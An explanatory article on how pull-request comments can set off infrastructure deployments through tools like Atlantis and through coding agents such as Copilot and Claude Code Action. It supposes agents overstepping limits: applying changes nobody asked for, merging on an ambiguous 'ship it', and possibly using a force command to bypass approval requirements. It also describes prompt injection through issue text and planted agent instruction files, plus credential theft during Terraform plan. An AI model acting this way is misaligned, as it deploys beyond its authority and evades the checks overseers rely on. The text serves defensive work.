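# Coding agents started by pull-request comments, and how to keep them from deploying by accident

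## How a pull-request comment can change a live system

A pull request (GitLab calls it a "merge request") proposes merging code changes from one branch of a repository into another, usually the main branch. It has a discussion thread where colleagues ask questions, object and approve. Many teams have connected programs to that thread. Some of these programs change running systems when a person types a fixed phrase such as "atlantis apply" or "/deploy". Others are coding agents, language-model systems that take a comment as a task and start editing the code. If a repository uses both, a comment can trigger a deployment that nobody intended. Deployment here means any change to a running system, including a new server, a software release or even a temporary test copy.

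According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request's page shows the conversation, commits, automated check results and changed files. Reviewers can comment directly on lines in the changed files. A merge box shows which reviews or checks are still missing. The author normally creates a branch, commits changes to it, opens the pull request, revises it in response to comments and merges it.

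### Who can comment

Anyone can comment on a pull request in a public repository. Administrators can restrict who may approve a pull request or request changes to it, but everyone can still comment, according to GitHub's *Managing pull request reviews in your repository*. A separate setting keeps outsiders from commenting, but GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* says it lasts only 24 hours to six months, so it cannot serve as a permanent access rule.

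Only people who have been given a role by the owner can access a private repository. GitHub has five standard roles, from Read up to Admin, and Read is enough to comment, according to Packt's *Role-based access*. The permissions table in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists Write, two levels above Read, as the lowest role that can push code and merge pull requests. Companies tend to give Read access freely to support staff, designers, contractors and auditors because reading seems harmless.

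According to the same table, anyone with Write access can edit other people's comments, so a comment under a colleague's name may include words the colleague didn't write.

### How a comment reaches a program

The hosting site reports comments to other programs in two main ways. With the older one, the webhook, an administrator registers a web address, and the site sends a message there whenever a chosen kind of event happens. The receiving server's owner decides what the server does next, and GitHub's *About webhooks* lists deploying to a production server as an ordinary use.

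The second means is a workflow, a list of automated steps that lives in the repository itself. GitHub runs the steps on a machine called a runner. A workflow can name the event `issue_comment` as its trigger, and despite the name this covers comments on pull requests too. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* sets out several details that matter later:

- The event fires when someone creates, edits or deletes a comment. All three start the workflow unless its author narrows the list, so correcting a typo in last month's "/deploy" comment can count as a new event.
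- The workflow file must exist on the default branch, and the run starts from the latest commit there. Nobody can rewrite the workflow inside a pull request and then start the rewritten version with an ordinary comment.
- A comment on a line of the diff is a different event, `pull_request_review_comment`, and it runs in the context of the pull request's merge branch.

GitHub sends the same type of event whether a comment says "Thanks, looks good" or "/deploy". The program that receives the event has to determine whether the comment is a command and whether the commenter is allowed to give it.

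### Plan and apply

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in text files and letting a program bring the real ones into line with the description. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is a widely used program of this kind. Suppose a pull request adds three lines:

```
resource "aws_sqs_queue" "orders" {
  name = "shop-orders"
}
```

These lines describe a message queue in Amazon's cloud, where an online shop might hold orders until another program processes them. Terraform handles the change in two stages. In the first, plan, it reads the current state of the real infrastructure, compares it with the files and proposes actions. Here it would propose adding one resource, changing none and destroying none. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, plan does not carry out the proposal. The second stage, apply, carries it out and creates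 the queue.

Suppose a later pull request deletes the three lines. The diff is just as short, but `plan` now lists one resource to destroy, and `apply` deletes the queue and any orders waiting in it. A reviewer who reads only the diff can miss how much more serious this change is, so people also review the plan.

Running a plan can also have side effects. Atlantis' *Security* warns that code in a pull request can run during planning, on a server that usually holds credentials for the infrastructure.

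When an engineer runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan, Terraform creates a new plan and asks the engineer to approve it before making changes, unless the engineer has turned off the prompt, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. If the engineer supplies a saved plan, Terraform applies it without asking. HashiCorp's *Command*, an older reference page, describes this form as intended mainly for automation. A tool that runs Terraform on a remote server therefore needs another signal that a person wants the change, and comment-driven tools use the comment as that signal.

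A good reason to move Terraform's apply step off people's laptops was that engineers could accidentally delete each other's changes. Atlantis' *Terraform And The Dangers Of Applying Locally* (2018) describes an engineer, Bob, who adds a firewall rule in an emergency and applies it from his own branch. His colleague Alice then applies her approved branch, which does not contain the new rule, and so deletes it. Atlantis, an open-source program that runs Terraform in response to comments, was its developers' answer to this problem. It applies all changes from one remote system using saved plans, and Terraform rejects a saved plan if the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made.

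### Apply first or merge first

A team can run apply from the open pull request and merge afterwards, or it can merge and let the merge start the apply.

Atlantis' developers argue for applying changes before the merge. In their experience, apply often fails after a clean plan because one resource depends on another or because the cloud provider requires a field that nobody set. Before the merge, the author can push a fix to the same branch and try again, whereas after the merge every attempted fix needs a new pull request. The developers give no failure rate and concede that there is a trade-off.

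GitHub (2015) described the same sequence for its own website. Engineers deployed the branch to production, watched for errors and merged the change only after it had worked there. They made several hundred deployments a week. If a branch caused problems, they redeployed the main branch, which still held the last good version. This way of rolling back suits web code better than infrastructure, because reapplying an old infrastructure description will recreate a deleted queue but not the orders that were in it.

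Applying a change before merging it also means that, until the merge, the main branch doesn't match the live system. *Locks and concurrency*, from the makers of Terrateam, another comment-driven tool, gives an example. Alice applies a change but doesn't merge it. Bob then applies a different change to the same resources and merges it. When Alice merges hers, the main branch has her version while the live system runs his. Locks prevent this. Atlantis' *Locking* explains that a plan in one pull request blocks plans for the same directory and workspace in all others until someone merges or closes the first pull request or discards its plan.

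Merging a change before applying it keeps the record simple, and the repository stays the "single source of truth", as HashiCorp's *Trigger HCP Terraform runs from VCS changes* puts it. HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow* explains that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, makes a trial plan when someone opens a pull request and queues a real run when the commits reach the chosen branch. The weakness of this approach is that a failed apply is easy to overlook. According to HashiCorp, the service does not report the apply's result to the pull request's status checks, so a change can show a green mark from its plan even though the apply failed.

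Most parties to this debate sell or maintain a tool built either for applying changes before merging or for merging first. *Terraform Apply*, by the consultancy Cloud Posse, recommends merging first for most organisations, but acknowledges that applying earlier catches failures sooner. GitLab's infrastructure team looked at Atlantis because the results of the team's policy checks were in job logs, where few people saw them. The team thought this was partly why the checks went largely unused.

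The risk of accidental deployment depends on which human action triggers it. GitHub requires the Write role to merge but only Read to comment, so if a comment triggers deployment, any stricter rule has to come from the tool or the workflow. Terramate's *Mastering Terraform workflows apply before merge vs apply after merge* lists limiting apply to certain people and teams among the extra problems of applying before merging. Terramate has a product to sell, but the point follows from the permissions table. If merging triggers deployment, a person or agent that merges only to tidy up will also deploy, even if the word "deploy" appears nowhere.

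### From the chat room to the pull request

People gave machines commands in chat before they did so in pull requests. GitHub's engineers had a chat bot called Hubot, and GitHub's *Say Hello to Hubot* (2011) lists shipping code among its jobs. Newland's *ChatOps at GitHub* (2013) describes how the company's operations staff deployed code, monitored systems and set up servers by typing commands in shared chat rooms. Working this way also let colleagues see what others were doing and helped newcomers learn by watching. GitHub's *Using ChatOps to help Actions on-call engineers* (2021) compares a chat command to one typed in a terminal, except that teammates see the command and its result.

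By 2015 GitHub used "/deploy" for almost everything, including internet address records and monitoring alerts, and had added checks to the command. According to GitHub, Hubot blocked a deployment if tests were still running or had failed, locked an environment while someone was trying out a branch there, and accepted the command only in the proper chat room. A variant of the command overrode these checks in emergencies. One environment, the "branch lab", gave each branch its own isolated copy of the site at its own web address, an early form of preview environment.

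The habit then spread to comments. IssueOps' *Comment workflow setup* shows how to build approval processes on GitHub from comments such as ".approve" and ".deny". The practice is still gaining support. In June 2026, Depot (2026), a company that runs automated builds and tests, added comment triggers so that customers could move such workflows to its service without rewriting them. Unlike GitHub's chat rooms, which were for its own staff, a pull-request thread in a public repository is open to strangers.

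People now use the same pull-request comment box to talk to each other, instruct coding agents and order deployments. Blocks' *github.issue_comment*, a documentation page for an agent-building platform, shows how a developer registers an agent for GitHub's comment event and receives the comment as the agent's input. In 2026, security researchers at Microsoft explained that workflows were designed to carry out predefined steps, but an agent inside a workflow interprets ordinary language and chooses its next action, on a runner that may also hold the repository's token and cloud credentials.

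### The shop-infra example

An invented repository called shop-infra will serve as the running example. It belongs to an online retailer and is private.

| Feature of shop-infra (invented) | Setting |
|---|---|
| People who can comment | 40 |
| People among them who can write, and so can merge | 12 |
| People among those 12 who may deploy to production, by company policy | 3 |
| Coding agent | One, which starts when a comment addresses it |
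| Comment-driven infrastructure tool | One, which plans and applies from the open pull request |
| Preview environments | One for each pull request, built automatically |
| Production deployment | Starts on every merge to the main branch |

The policy names three deployers, but the system does not enforce that limit by itself. Twelve people can merge, and a merge deploys. If the infrastructure tool accepts commands from any commenter, forty people can change the infrastructure. For example, according to an older edition of Atlantis' *Apply Requirements*, anyone who could comment on a pull request could run the apply once the pull request had met the conditions for it.

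An attacker's comment can start an unwanted deployment in shop-infra. In a public repository, the attacker needs no special access. In shop-infra, he needs one of the forty accounts or a way to get his text in front of the agent, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pastes into the thread. Atlantis' developers list unwanted plan and apply comments on legitimate pull requests among the ways to exploit their tool, and Microsoft's researchers saw people trying to steer agents through the text of issues and pull requests in public repositories. Both attacks exploit systems that treat text as an order because of where it appears, without checking who wrote it.

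An accidental deployment can also start with an ambiguous comment from someone who is authorized to deploy. A tutorial on DEV Community gives a workflow that deploys whenever a pull-request comment contains the string "/deploy". "Please don't run /deploy before Monday" would trigger it, as would a reply that quotes an earlier command. An agent may also act on a comment that contains no explicit command. If one of the three deployers writes "looks ready, ship it" to the agent, she may mean that the code is good enough to merge next week, but the agent may merge it immediately, which in shop-infra triggers a deployment.

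An agent can also do more than anyone asked. Suppose a deployer tells it to repair a failing plan. The agent corrects the file, and the plan succeeds. It then posts the apply command to confirm that the fix works. No attacker was involved, and the instruction was clear. Checking who wrote the original request would not stop this, because the deployer was entitled to make it. Checking who wrote the apply command helps only if the tool can distinguish the agent's comments from the deployer's.

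## Infrastructure tools that obey comments

Suppose shop-infra uses Atlantis, and an engineer named Priya opens the pull request that adds the orders queue. Atlantis checks several things before it creates the queue, mostly about the repository and the pull request. By default, it doesn't check whether the person who types the command is one of the three people allowed to deploy.

### From the webhook to the plan

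Atlantis is a server that the company runs itself. When Priya opens the pull request, GitHub sends the server a webhook. According to Atlantis' *Events Controller*, the server handles pull-request and comment events and ignores all others.

The server must check that each message is genuine and concerns a repository it is allowed to work on. A webhook secret, shared between GitHub and the server, shows that GitHub sent the message. An allowlist names the repositories the server will accept, which can be a single repository, every repository in an organisation or any repository at all. Without the secret, an attacker could get past the allowlist by forging a message from an allowed repository, according to Atlantis. GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* describes a dedicated Atlantis server for one service, with a single allowed repository and a randomly generated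 32-character secret.

Atlantis also ignores draft pull requests and pull requests from forks unless an administrator enables support for them, according to its *Server Configuration*. A fork is a separate copy of a repository that outsiders use to propose changes to projects they can't write to.

Priya's pull request passes these checks. Atlantis runs `terraform plan` on her branch, saves the plan on the server and posts the output in the thread. The output shows one resource to add. Atlantis makes a new plan whenever she pushes more commits.

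### What "atlantis apply" covers

Priya now comments "atlantis apply", and GitHub sends another webhook. According to the Atlantis code documentation on pkg.go.dev, which covers an older release, a comment has to open with "atlantis", "run" or the handle of Atlantis' own account, followed by a command such as "plan" or "apply". This is stricter than a workflow that reacts to "/deploy" anywhere in a comment. Atlantis would ignore "Please don't apply this before Monday", but it would treat "run apply" as a command even if a reviewer wrote it to ask Priya to apply the change.

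Atlantis then checks any conditions the team has set and runs Terraform with the saved plan. Because the plan is already fixed, Atlantis ignores options in the apply comment that would change it, such as `-target`, which normally limits Terraform to one resource. Someone who adds `-target` to be careful will still apply the whole plan.

If an "atlantis apply" comment doesn't name a directory, project or workspace, Atlantis applies every unapplied plan in the pull request, including any that someone requested separately since the last full plan. Suppose Priya's pull request adds one queue to staging and another to production. A colleague wants to know what removing the company's old reporting system would do, so he asks Atlantis in the same thread for a plan that destroys everything in the `reports` directory. He only wants to read the output, but Atlantis saves the plan. When Priya comments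 "atlantis apply", Atlantis creates both queues and destroys the reporting system.

Priya could have avoided this by writing `atlantis apply -d production`, which applies only the plan for that directory. A new push or a bare `atlantis plan` would also have discarded her colleague's plan, and `atlantis unlock` discards every plan in the pull request. The code has a `DisableApplyAll` setting, whose name suggests that an administrator can turn off the bare `atlantis apply`.

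Atlantis cannot interrupt a running command, including an apply. Commenting "atlantis cancel" only removes commands that are still waiting in the queue.

Atlantis can also merge the pull request after an apply, through an automerge setting that is off by default. With automerge on, Atlantis requires every plan in the pull request to succeed before it applies any of them. In shop-infra every merge starts a production deployment, so a single "atlantis apply" could change the infrastructure, merge the pull request and release the shop's software.

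### The apply requirements

A team can set conditions that a pull request must meet before Atlantis applies it. Atlantis' *Command Requirements* defines three, all off by default.

| Requirement | What Atlantis checks | What it doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| `approved` | Someone other than the author has approved the pull request | Whether that person may deploy, or has read the plan |
| `mergeable` | The hosting site would allow a merge | Anything that the site's merge rules leave out |
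| `undiverged` | The base branch hasn't changed since the latest plan | Who approved the change, or who is applying it |

On GitHub, anyone with Read access can give the approval that `approved` requires. Any of shop-infra's forty people could therefore approve Priya's change, unless an administrator has restricted approvals. If a coding agent opens the pull request under its own account, the agent is the author, so the person who gave it the task can approve the change.

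How much `mergeable` checks depends on the hosting site. On GitHub, a pull request in a repository without branch protection is mergeable unless it conflicts with the base branch. With branch protection, a team can require passing tests, named reviewers or approval from the people responsible for particular files, and `mergeable` enforces those rules before an apply. On GitLab, it checks for the project's required approvals. On Bitbucket, Atlantis can check only for conflicts.

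Using `mergeable` can also create a deadlock. Some teams block the merge until the apply has succeeded, so the pull request can't become mergeable before the apply, and Atlantis won't apply it until it is mergeable. On GitHub, Atlantis has an option to ignore its own apply status when checking whether a pull request is mergeable. Terrateam's developers hit the same problem. *Announcing Apply Requirements* explains that GitHub's interface reported whether a pull request was mergeable but not why, so they built separate requirements into their tool.

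The `undiverged` requirement guards against a plan that is outdated because a colleague has since merged something else. It works only if Atlantis uses its "merge" checkout strategy, in which it runs the plan on a temporary merge of the pull request and the base branch.

None of these requirements depends on what the plan will do, so a pull request that deletes the customer database can pass them as easily as one that adds a queue. They also don't restrict who can type the command, since anyone who can comment can still type it, according to the same page.

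GitLab's guide shows how one company configures this in practice. These lines come from the settings file on the Atlantis server, with some lines left out and the order changed:

```yaml
repos:
  - id: REPOSITORY-URL
    apply_requirements: [approved, mergeable]
    policy_check: true
    allowed_overrides: [delete_source_branch_on_merge]
    workflow: SERVICE-NAME
```

The `apply_requirements` line requires an approval and a mergeable pull request. `policy_check` turns on automated checks of the plan, such as a rule against opening a server to the whole internet. `allowed_overrides` lists the server settings that the repository may change for itself, which here include only whether to delete a branch after the merge. To test a new setup, GitLab's engineers open a merge request, check that a plan appears, approve the request and comment "atlantis apply".

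In this guide, the repository's settings file lists a development environment and then a production environment, and turns on automerge. If a merge request changes both, commenting "atlantis apply" with no arguments applies the changes to development and then to production, without requiring a second comment.

Anyone copying an older configuration should check where it sets the requirements. Atlantis' *Releases* lists the removal of the old server settings for `approved`, `mergeable` and `undiverged`, though the requirements page still mentions setting them with server flags. It is safer to set them in the server's `repos.yaml` file, which GitLab's lines come from.

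### Four ways to exploit Atlantis

Atlantis' developers list four ways in which someone could exploit the tool:

- A pull request contains Terraform code that runs a hostile program during `plan`. It can do this through a malicious provider (a plug-in that connects Terraform to a cloud service) or through an "external data source", which gets a value by running a program.
- A pull request contains a `local-exec` block, which runs a command on the server during `apply`.
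- A pull request changes `atlantis.yaml`, the repository's own Atlantis settings file, so that it defines hostile build commands.
- Someone comments "atlantis plan" or "atlantis apply" on a legitimate pull request when its owner doesn't want Terraform to run.

Posting an unwanted comment takes no hostile code or skill. It is also the danger most likely to happen by accident, because a hurried colleague or a coding agent can write the same two words as an attacker.

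The developers' main advice is not to use Atlantis on public repositories, where anyone can comment, and to leave support for pull requests from forks turned off. They also recommend using the webhook secret and repository allowlist, encrypting the connection so that nobody can steal the secret in transit, and setting a password on the server's web page.

They also restrict the arguments a comment can carry. A plan comment can make Terraform load its variables from a particular file on the server, which might expose a file the commenter shouldn't see. Atlantis therefore accepts only files on an allowlist, which by default covers its own data directory.

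Most of this advice keeps outsiders away from the server but does little to restrict the forty people who can already comment in shop-infra. Atlantis' *Repo and Project Permissions* describes an optional setting that lets an administrator reserve commands for certain teams.

### Approval can come too late

Requiring approval only before `apply` doesn't protect the server's credentials from code that runs during `plan`. Suppose an attacker has taken over the account of a contractor who has Write access to shop-infra. At 9:00 he opens a pull request containing hostile Terraform code. Atlantis automatically runs `plan`, and the code runs with access to the server's credentials. At 9:20 Priya reads the diff and refuses to approve it, which prevents the apply, but the attacker has already had the credentials for twenty minutes.

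vicevirus explains in *Why Letting Anyone Run Terraform on Your Runner* that Terraform has to read data sources to work out what the plan should contain. If a data source gets its value from a program, that program runs during the plan. A `local-exec` block normally runs after Terraform has created a resource, so it has to wait for the apply.

Atlantis' developers suggest three defences. A team can install approved providers on the server in advance and block its outgoing connections. It can run an internal registry of providers and block public ones. Or it can add a check before the plan that rejects forbidden providers or data sources, or pull requests from unauthorised users.

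According to a personal blog post by vicevirus, the first two defences don't stop Terraform's built-in functions from reading files on the server. These functions need no extra provider or outgoing connection. The files' contents can end up in the plan's output, which Atlantis posts in the thread. A team can't simply ban the functions, because ordinary Terraform code uses them to load certificates and policy documents. The post isn't a formal security assessment, but its central claim about code running during `plan` matches Atlantis' documentation.

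Atlantis runs its policy checks after the plan, so GitLab's `policy_check: true` can catch a dangerous infrastructure change but can't stop code that has already run. A check on the Terraform code itself has to run before Terraform starts.

Atlantis's `plan_requirements` setting can also require an approval before `plan`. This would have protected the credentials from the hijacked account if the reviewer had spotted the hostile code. But reviewers must then approve the code before they can see its plan, and a short diff can hide a destructive change. The same approval would also satisfy `approved` at the apply stage, so nobody would have to approve again after reading the plan.

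Giving the plan weaker credentials is sensible, but it achieves little if the server running the plan can also use stronger ones. GitLab's guide sets up a read-only and a read-write cloud account for each environment and lets the Atlantis server act as either, so hostile code running during the plan could use the read-write account. Giving each service its own Atlantis server offers better protection, because stolen credentials then give access only to that service's systems.

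### Settings that the pull request can change

Atlantis reads `atlantis.yaml` from the pull request's branch, not from the main branch. This is convenient for an engineer who adds a new directory and wants Atlantis to plan it straight away. But it also lets the author of a pull request change some of the rules that Atlantis applies to that pull request.

By default, Atlantis restricts the most sensitive settings in this file, and the server's administrator decides which restrictions to lift. In one example from the documentation on apply requirements, the administrator lets repositories set their own, and a repository sets none for staging but requires `mergeable` for production. An author could then delete the production requirement in the same pull request they want to apply, and Atlantis would use the new file and enforce no requirement. Production requirements should be set on the server,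 where a pull request can't change them.

Custom workflows are more dangerous because they can contain arbitrary commands. Atlantis' *Custom Workflows* explains that an administrator can let a repository choose among workflows defined on the server, and can also let it define its own by setting `allow_custom_workflows` to true. With that setting, anyone who can push a branch can write commands for the server to run during a plan. GitLab's configuration gives repositories neither permission and specifies the workflow on the server.

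Even a careful setup may let pull requests change some settings. GitLab's guide turns on automerge in the repository's `atlantis.yaml`, although automerge isn't among the overrides that the server allows, so it seems that a pull request can turn on automerge for itself. In shop-infra, an infrastructure change would then also trigger a software release, so reviewers should read changes to `atlantis.yaml` as closely as changes to the infrastructure.

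### Other designs

GitHub's branch-deploy is an action (a reusable workflow step) that isn't tied to Terraform. The comment ".deploy" deploys the pull request's current branch, and ".noop" starts a trial run. GitHub (2023) recommends deploying before merging, as the company did for its own website. An engineer can roll back by commenting ".deploy main".

By default, GitHub's *branch-deploy* accepts commands only from accounts with Write, Maintain or Admin permission, which in shop-infra would reduce the number of possible deployers from forty to twelve. Its sample workflow responds only to newly created comments, so editing an old ".deploy" comment does nothing.

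The workflow file, unlike `atlantis.yaml`, comes from the main branch, so a pull request can't change the list of steps. But if a step calls a script from the branch being deployed, the author of the pull request controls that script. Teams using branch-deploy also decide what ".noop" and ".deploy" do, so they have to make sure that ".deploy" carries out what ".noop" displayed. Atlantis instead applies the plan that it saved.

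Terrateam works more like Atlantis. Commenting "terrateam apply" with no arguments applies all the saved plans from the pull request. Terrateam deletes saved plans after 14 days, so the command can't apply a forgotten plan older than that.

Terrateam's apply requirements can name particular approvers, and a team can require approval from any one of them or from all of them. For example, shop-infra could require approval from one of the three authorised deployers. Terrateam checks the requirements at every attempted apply, whether a person or an automatic trigger started it. However, the command "terrateam apply-force" bypasses all of these requirements. Terrateam's documentation says that only authorised users should run it. A coding agent trying to get past a failed requirement could find the command in this public documentation, so the team needs to restrict who can use it.

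Hosted services vary just as much. env0 offers plan and apply from comments and calls this the "Atlantis-style workflow". HCP Terraform, as described earlier, uses the merge as the signal. Codefresh, a hosted build service, accepts comments only from the repository's owner or its collaborators and ignores people who have access only through a team, according to its help page *Pull Request Comments are not triggering a build*. The rule surprises enough legitimate users to need that page, but it shows that a service can check who wrote a comment before acting on it.

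| Tool | Who may start the deployment | What it deploys | Deploy or merge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | By default, anyone who can comment | The saved plans for the pull request | Deploy |
| branch-deploy | By default, accounts with at least Write permission | The pull request's current branch | Deploy |
| Terrateam | Depends on the team's settings; requirements can name approvers | The saved plans for the pull request | Usually deploy |
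| HCP Terraform, when a merge starts the run | Anyone who can merge | The commits that reach the chosen branch | Merge |

The commands for the three comment-driven tools in the table, "atlantis apply", ".deploy" and "terrateam apply", don't identify the commit the commenter means to deploy. If Priya reads a plan and the author then pushes another commit, her comment may deploy changes she hasn't read, unless the team ties approvals to a particular commit.

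### Comments written by bots

The evidence suggests that Atlantis doesn't ignore comments from bot accounts, so a coding agent with such an account may be able to deploy by posting "atlantis apply".

Atlantis' documentation says that anyone who can comment can apply, and it makes no exception for bots. Its account of how the server processes a comment doesn't mention checking the author's account type. In the older code documentation, the function that recognises commands receives the comment's text and the name of the hosting site, but not the author. Atlantis passes the author's name to a later stage, which includes the optional team check. None of the listed components appears to filter out bots, but this documentation shows only what information each function receives, not its full code, so there could be a check it doesn't show.

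At least one organisation relies on software to write these comments. Statistics Norway's *atlantis_apply_all* describes a program that looks through a set of repositories, asks its user for one confirmation and then posts "atlantis apply" on their open pull requests, up to a chosen maximum. This shows that people build automation that depends on Atlantis obeying comments no person typed. The program may post under its user's name, though, so it doesn't show whether Atlantis would obey a bot account.

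Some coding agents do filter bot comments. According to Devin's *Bot comment settings*, Devin treats a commenter as a bot if GitHub labels the account as one or its username ends in "[bot]". Users can block all bots or allow selected ones. Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, also doesn't let bot comments trigger them. This is mostly for security, partly to prevent one automation from setting off another, according to a reply in *Automations*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

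The same reply explains how to get around the filter. If a program posts with a person's access token, GitHub shows that person as the author, and Cursor accepts the comment. A bot filter in Atlantis could likewise stop an agent that uses a bot account, but not one that posts with Priya's token.

It is safest to assume that Atlantis will run commands from shop-infra's coding agent. The team can test part of this without changing the infrastructure by having the agent comment "atlantis version", which only prints Terraform's version number. If Atlantis replies, it accepts commands from that account. If it doesn't, the team still needs to find out why, because the server may ignore bots or may have been briefly offline.

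## Coding agents that start from a comment

How much a coding agent in shop-infra could deploy by mistake depends a good deal on where it runs. Vendor-hosted agents run on machines that the vendor prepares for each task. They include GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, Google's Jules and Cursor's cloud agents. Workflow agents run as a step in the repository's own workflow, on the team's runner. They include Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Agentic Workflows.

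The difference determines which secrets the agent can reach. A workflow agent shares its runner with whatever else the job needs, which Microsoft says can include cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services. If shop-infra's team adds Claude Code Action to the job that applies its Terraform changes, the agent shares a runner with a credential that can delete the orders queue.

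Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, has its own store of secrets. Collab365's *GitHub adds organization secrets for Copilot cloud agents* describes an "Agents" type of secret, separate from the secrets that workflows use. GitHub warns that running Copilot's code in workflows without approval may expose the workflow secrets, which suggests that the agent doesn't already have them.

You can't tell from a product's name which design it uses. Copilot also comes as a command-line program that GitHub lets teams run inside a workflow with the repository token. Claude and Codex can run as agents within GitHub once someone enables them in the repository's settings, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* (2026). Anyone judging a repository therefore needs to know which secrets are on the agent's machine and who put them there.

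### From "@copilot fix this" to a commit

Suppose Priya's pull request fails at the plan stage because she left out a required field. She comments "@copilot fix the failing plan".

GitHub first checks Priya's role. According to GitHub, only people with Write access can start Copilot cloud agent, so twelve of shop-infra's forty people can use it. That is far fewer than can comment, but four times as many as may deploy.

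The comment must also mention the agent. GitHub introduced this rule in August 2025 after user feedback. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that people can now leave notes on a pull request without Copilot taking them as commands. If a deployer writes "looks ready, ship it" without mentioning Copilot, it does nothing.

GitHub then passes the request to the agent. It withholds comments by people without Write access and removes text that a browser doesn't display, such as HTML comments. These filters depend on who posted the text and whether it is visible, not on where it came from, so a customer's bug report that Priya pastes into her comment would reach the agent.

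According to GitHub, Copilot works in its own temporary environment, where it can edit the code and run tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes). A firewall limits which internet addresses it can reach. Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to control the firewall for all their repositories at once, but GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that by default each repository keeps its own setting. An administrator of shop-infra could therefore turn the firewall off unless the company has set a stricter rule.

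Copilot would have to run `terraform plan` to confirm that the plan now succeeds, and that command normally needs access to the cloud account. A team that wants the agent to test its own work may be tempted to store a cloud credential among its secrets, which would remove much of the protection of running the agent on a separate machine.

Before finishing, Copilot scans its code for vulnerabilities, checks new dependencies against a database of known problems, and looks for exposed passwords and keys. It tries to fix what it finds and reports the result in the pull request summary, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*. These are checks for security flaws, so they can pass a change that deletes a database, as Atlantis' apply requirements can.

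Copilot then pushes a commit to Priya's branch, the only branch it can write to for this task. It can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly. Until March 2026, it would have opened a second pull request on top of hers, as GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) explains. Priya could then have reviewed the changes before merging them into her branch. Now Copilot opens a separate pull request only if she asks for one.

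The commit lists Copilot as its author and Priya as co-author. Its signature shows that Copilot made it, and its message links to the session log. If the fix later causes trouble, the team can find out who asked for it and what the agent did.

### What the push sets off

By default, Copilot's pushes don't start GitHub Actions workflows until someone with Write access reviews the changes and clicks "Approve and run workflows". This button has no effect on Atlantis, which receives push events through a webhook. Copilot's commit therefore starts a new plan immediately, which puts the server's credentials at risk, as any unreviewed code would.

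When Copilot opens its own pull request, a person has to act before Atlantis plans the change. Copilot creates the pull request as a draft and can't mark it as ready for review, and Atlantis ignores drafts by default. Priya's pull request was already open for review when she called the agent, so this delay doesn't apply.

Copilot cloud agent can't approve or merge pull requests. According to GitHub, if a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires. Without this rule, the developer could request a change from the agent and then approve it as though a colleague had written it.

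### The setting that skips workflow approval

In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets Copilot's pushes start workflows without waiting for approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for a person slows down testing, and that some teams want to iterate faster despite the risk. GitHub kept the approval requirement on by default, so a repository's administrator has to turn off "Require approval for workflow runs" to remove it.

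GitHub warns in its documentation, on the settings page, that unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. It advises reviewers to be especially careful with changes to workflow files, because a workflow triggered by a pull request may run the version the agent has just edited.

GitHub's reason is strongest for a repository whose workflows only run tests and hold no secrets. An agent that can't see its test results has to wait for a person after every attempt, and people who click the same button twenty times a day will probably stop reading the diff. But shop-infra also builds a preview environment for every pull request. If a workflow does this, Copilot's pushes will deploy previews without approval once the administrator turns off the requirement. GitHub documents only a single switch for the whole repository, so the team can't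 use it to let tests run without approval while still requiring approval for previews.

### Automations that wait for a phrase

Copilot can also start from a comment that doesn't mention it, if someone has set up an automation. An automation is a saved task that runs on a schedule or in response to an event in the repository. Since August 2026, that event can be a new comment on an issue or pull request, and the person who creates the automation chooses the text that triggers it, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). GitHub suggests uses such as updating documentation or investigating an error.

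Anyone with Write access can create an automation, and nobody else can see it, not even the repository's administrators. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* explains that GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so they don't go through pull requests and have no version history there. Other people can see the sessions an automation starts, including the prompt, but only after it has run.

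Suppose one of the twelve people with write access to shop-infra creates an automation that has Copilot tidy the branch and push the result when a comment contains "ready to ship". Two months later, a colleague who doesn't know about the automation writes those words in a comment, and Copilot changes the branch. An administrator could have read every workflow file in the repository without finding the automation.

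To limit what can go wrong, GitHub offers automations only in private and internal repositories. They ignore events from people without Write access unless the automation's creator opts in. The creator also chooses which tools the automation may use, such as pushing changes or editing labels. Workflows still wait for approval by default, which matters because one automation can open a pull request that triggers another. Owners can also block Copilot cloud agent in chosen repositories, as GitHub describes.

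### The same request with a workflow agent

If shop-infra used Claude Code Action, Priya's comment would start a workflow on the team's runner. The action reads the event, fetches the pull request's details, builds a prompt and connects the agent to its tools. It also updates a comment with its progress.

People normally seem to need write access to start the action. Microsoft's researchers had to enable it for people without write access before they could test how it handled outsiders.

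Besides the comment that started the run, the prompt for a workflow agent of this type may include the pull request's diff, title, description and other comments. So any of the forty people who can comment in shop-infra could influence the agent, even though Priya gave the order. If the agent had been Copilot cloud agent, GitHub would have withheld from it any comments by the twenty-eight who lack Write access.

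Files in the branch can also act as instructions. Claude, Codex and Gemini look for files named `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`, in which a team describes how the agent should work. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that when a workflow checks out a pull request, the agent can load the pull request's version of such a file and give it more authority than ordinary text. Someone who submits a change can therefore add instructions for the agent that reviews it.

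The agent usually acts through the repository token, whose permissions depend on the workflow. It can run shell commands and post comments, and in more advanced setups it can also edit and commit files and open pull requests. In some configurations it can start further workflows. Workflow agents share no built-in limit like the rule that restricts Copilot to a single branch, so the team has to choose these limits itself.

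Claude Code Action has a sandbox that hides secrets from shell commands, and it turns on automatically if people without Write access can start the agent. Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool bypassed this protection, and Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026. Keeping a secret off the runner removes the need to protect it there.

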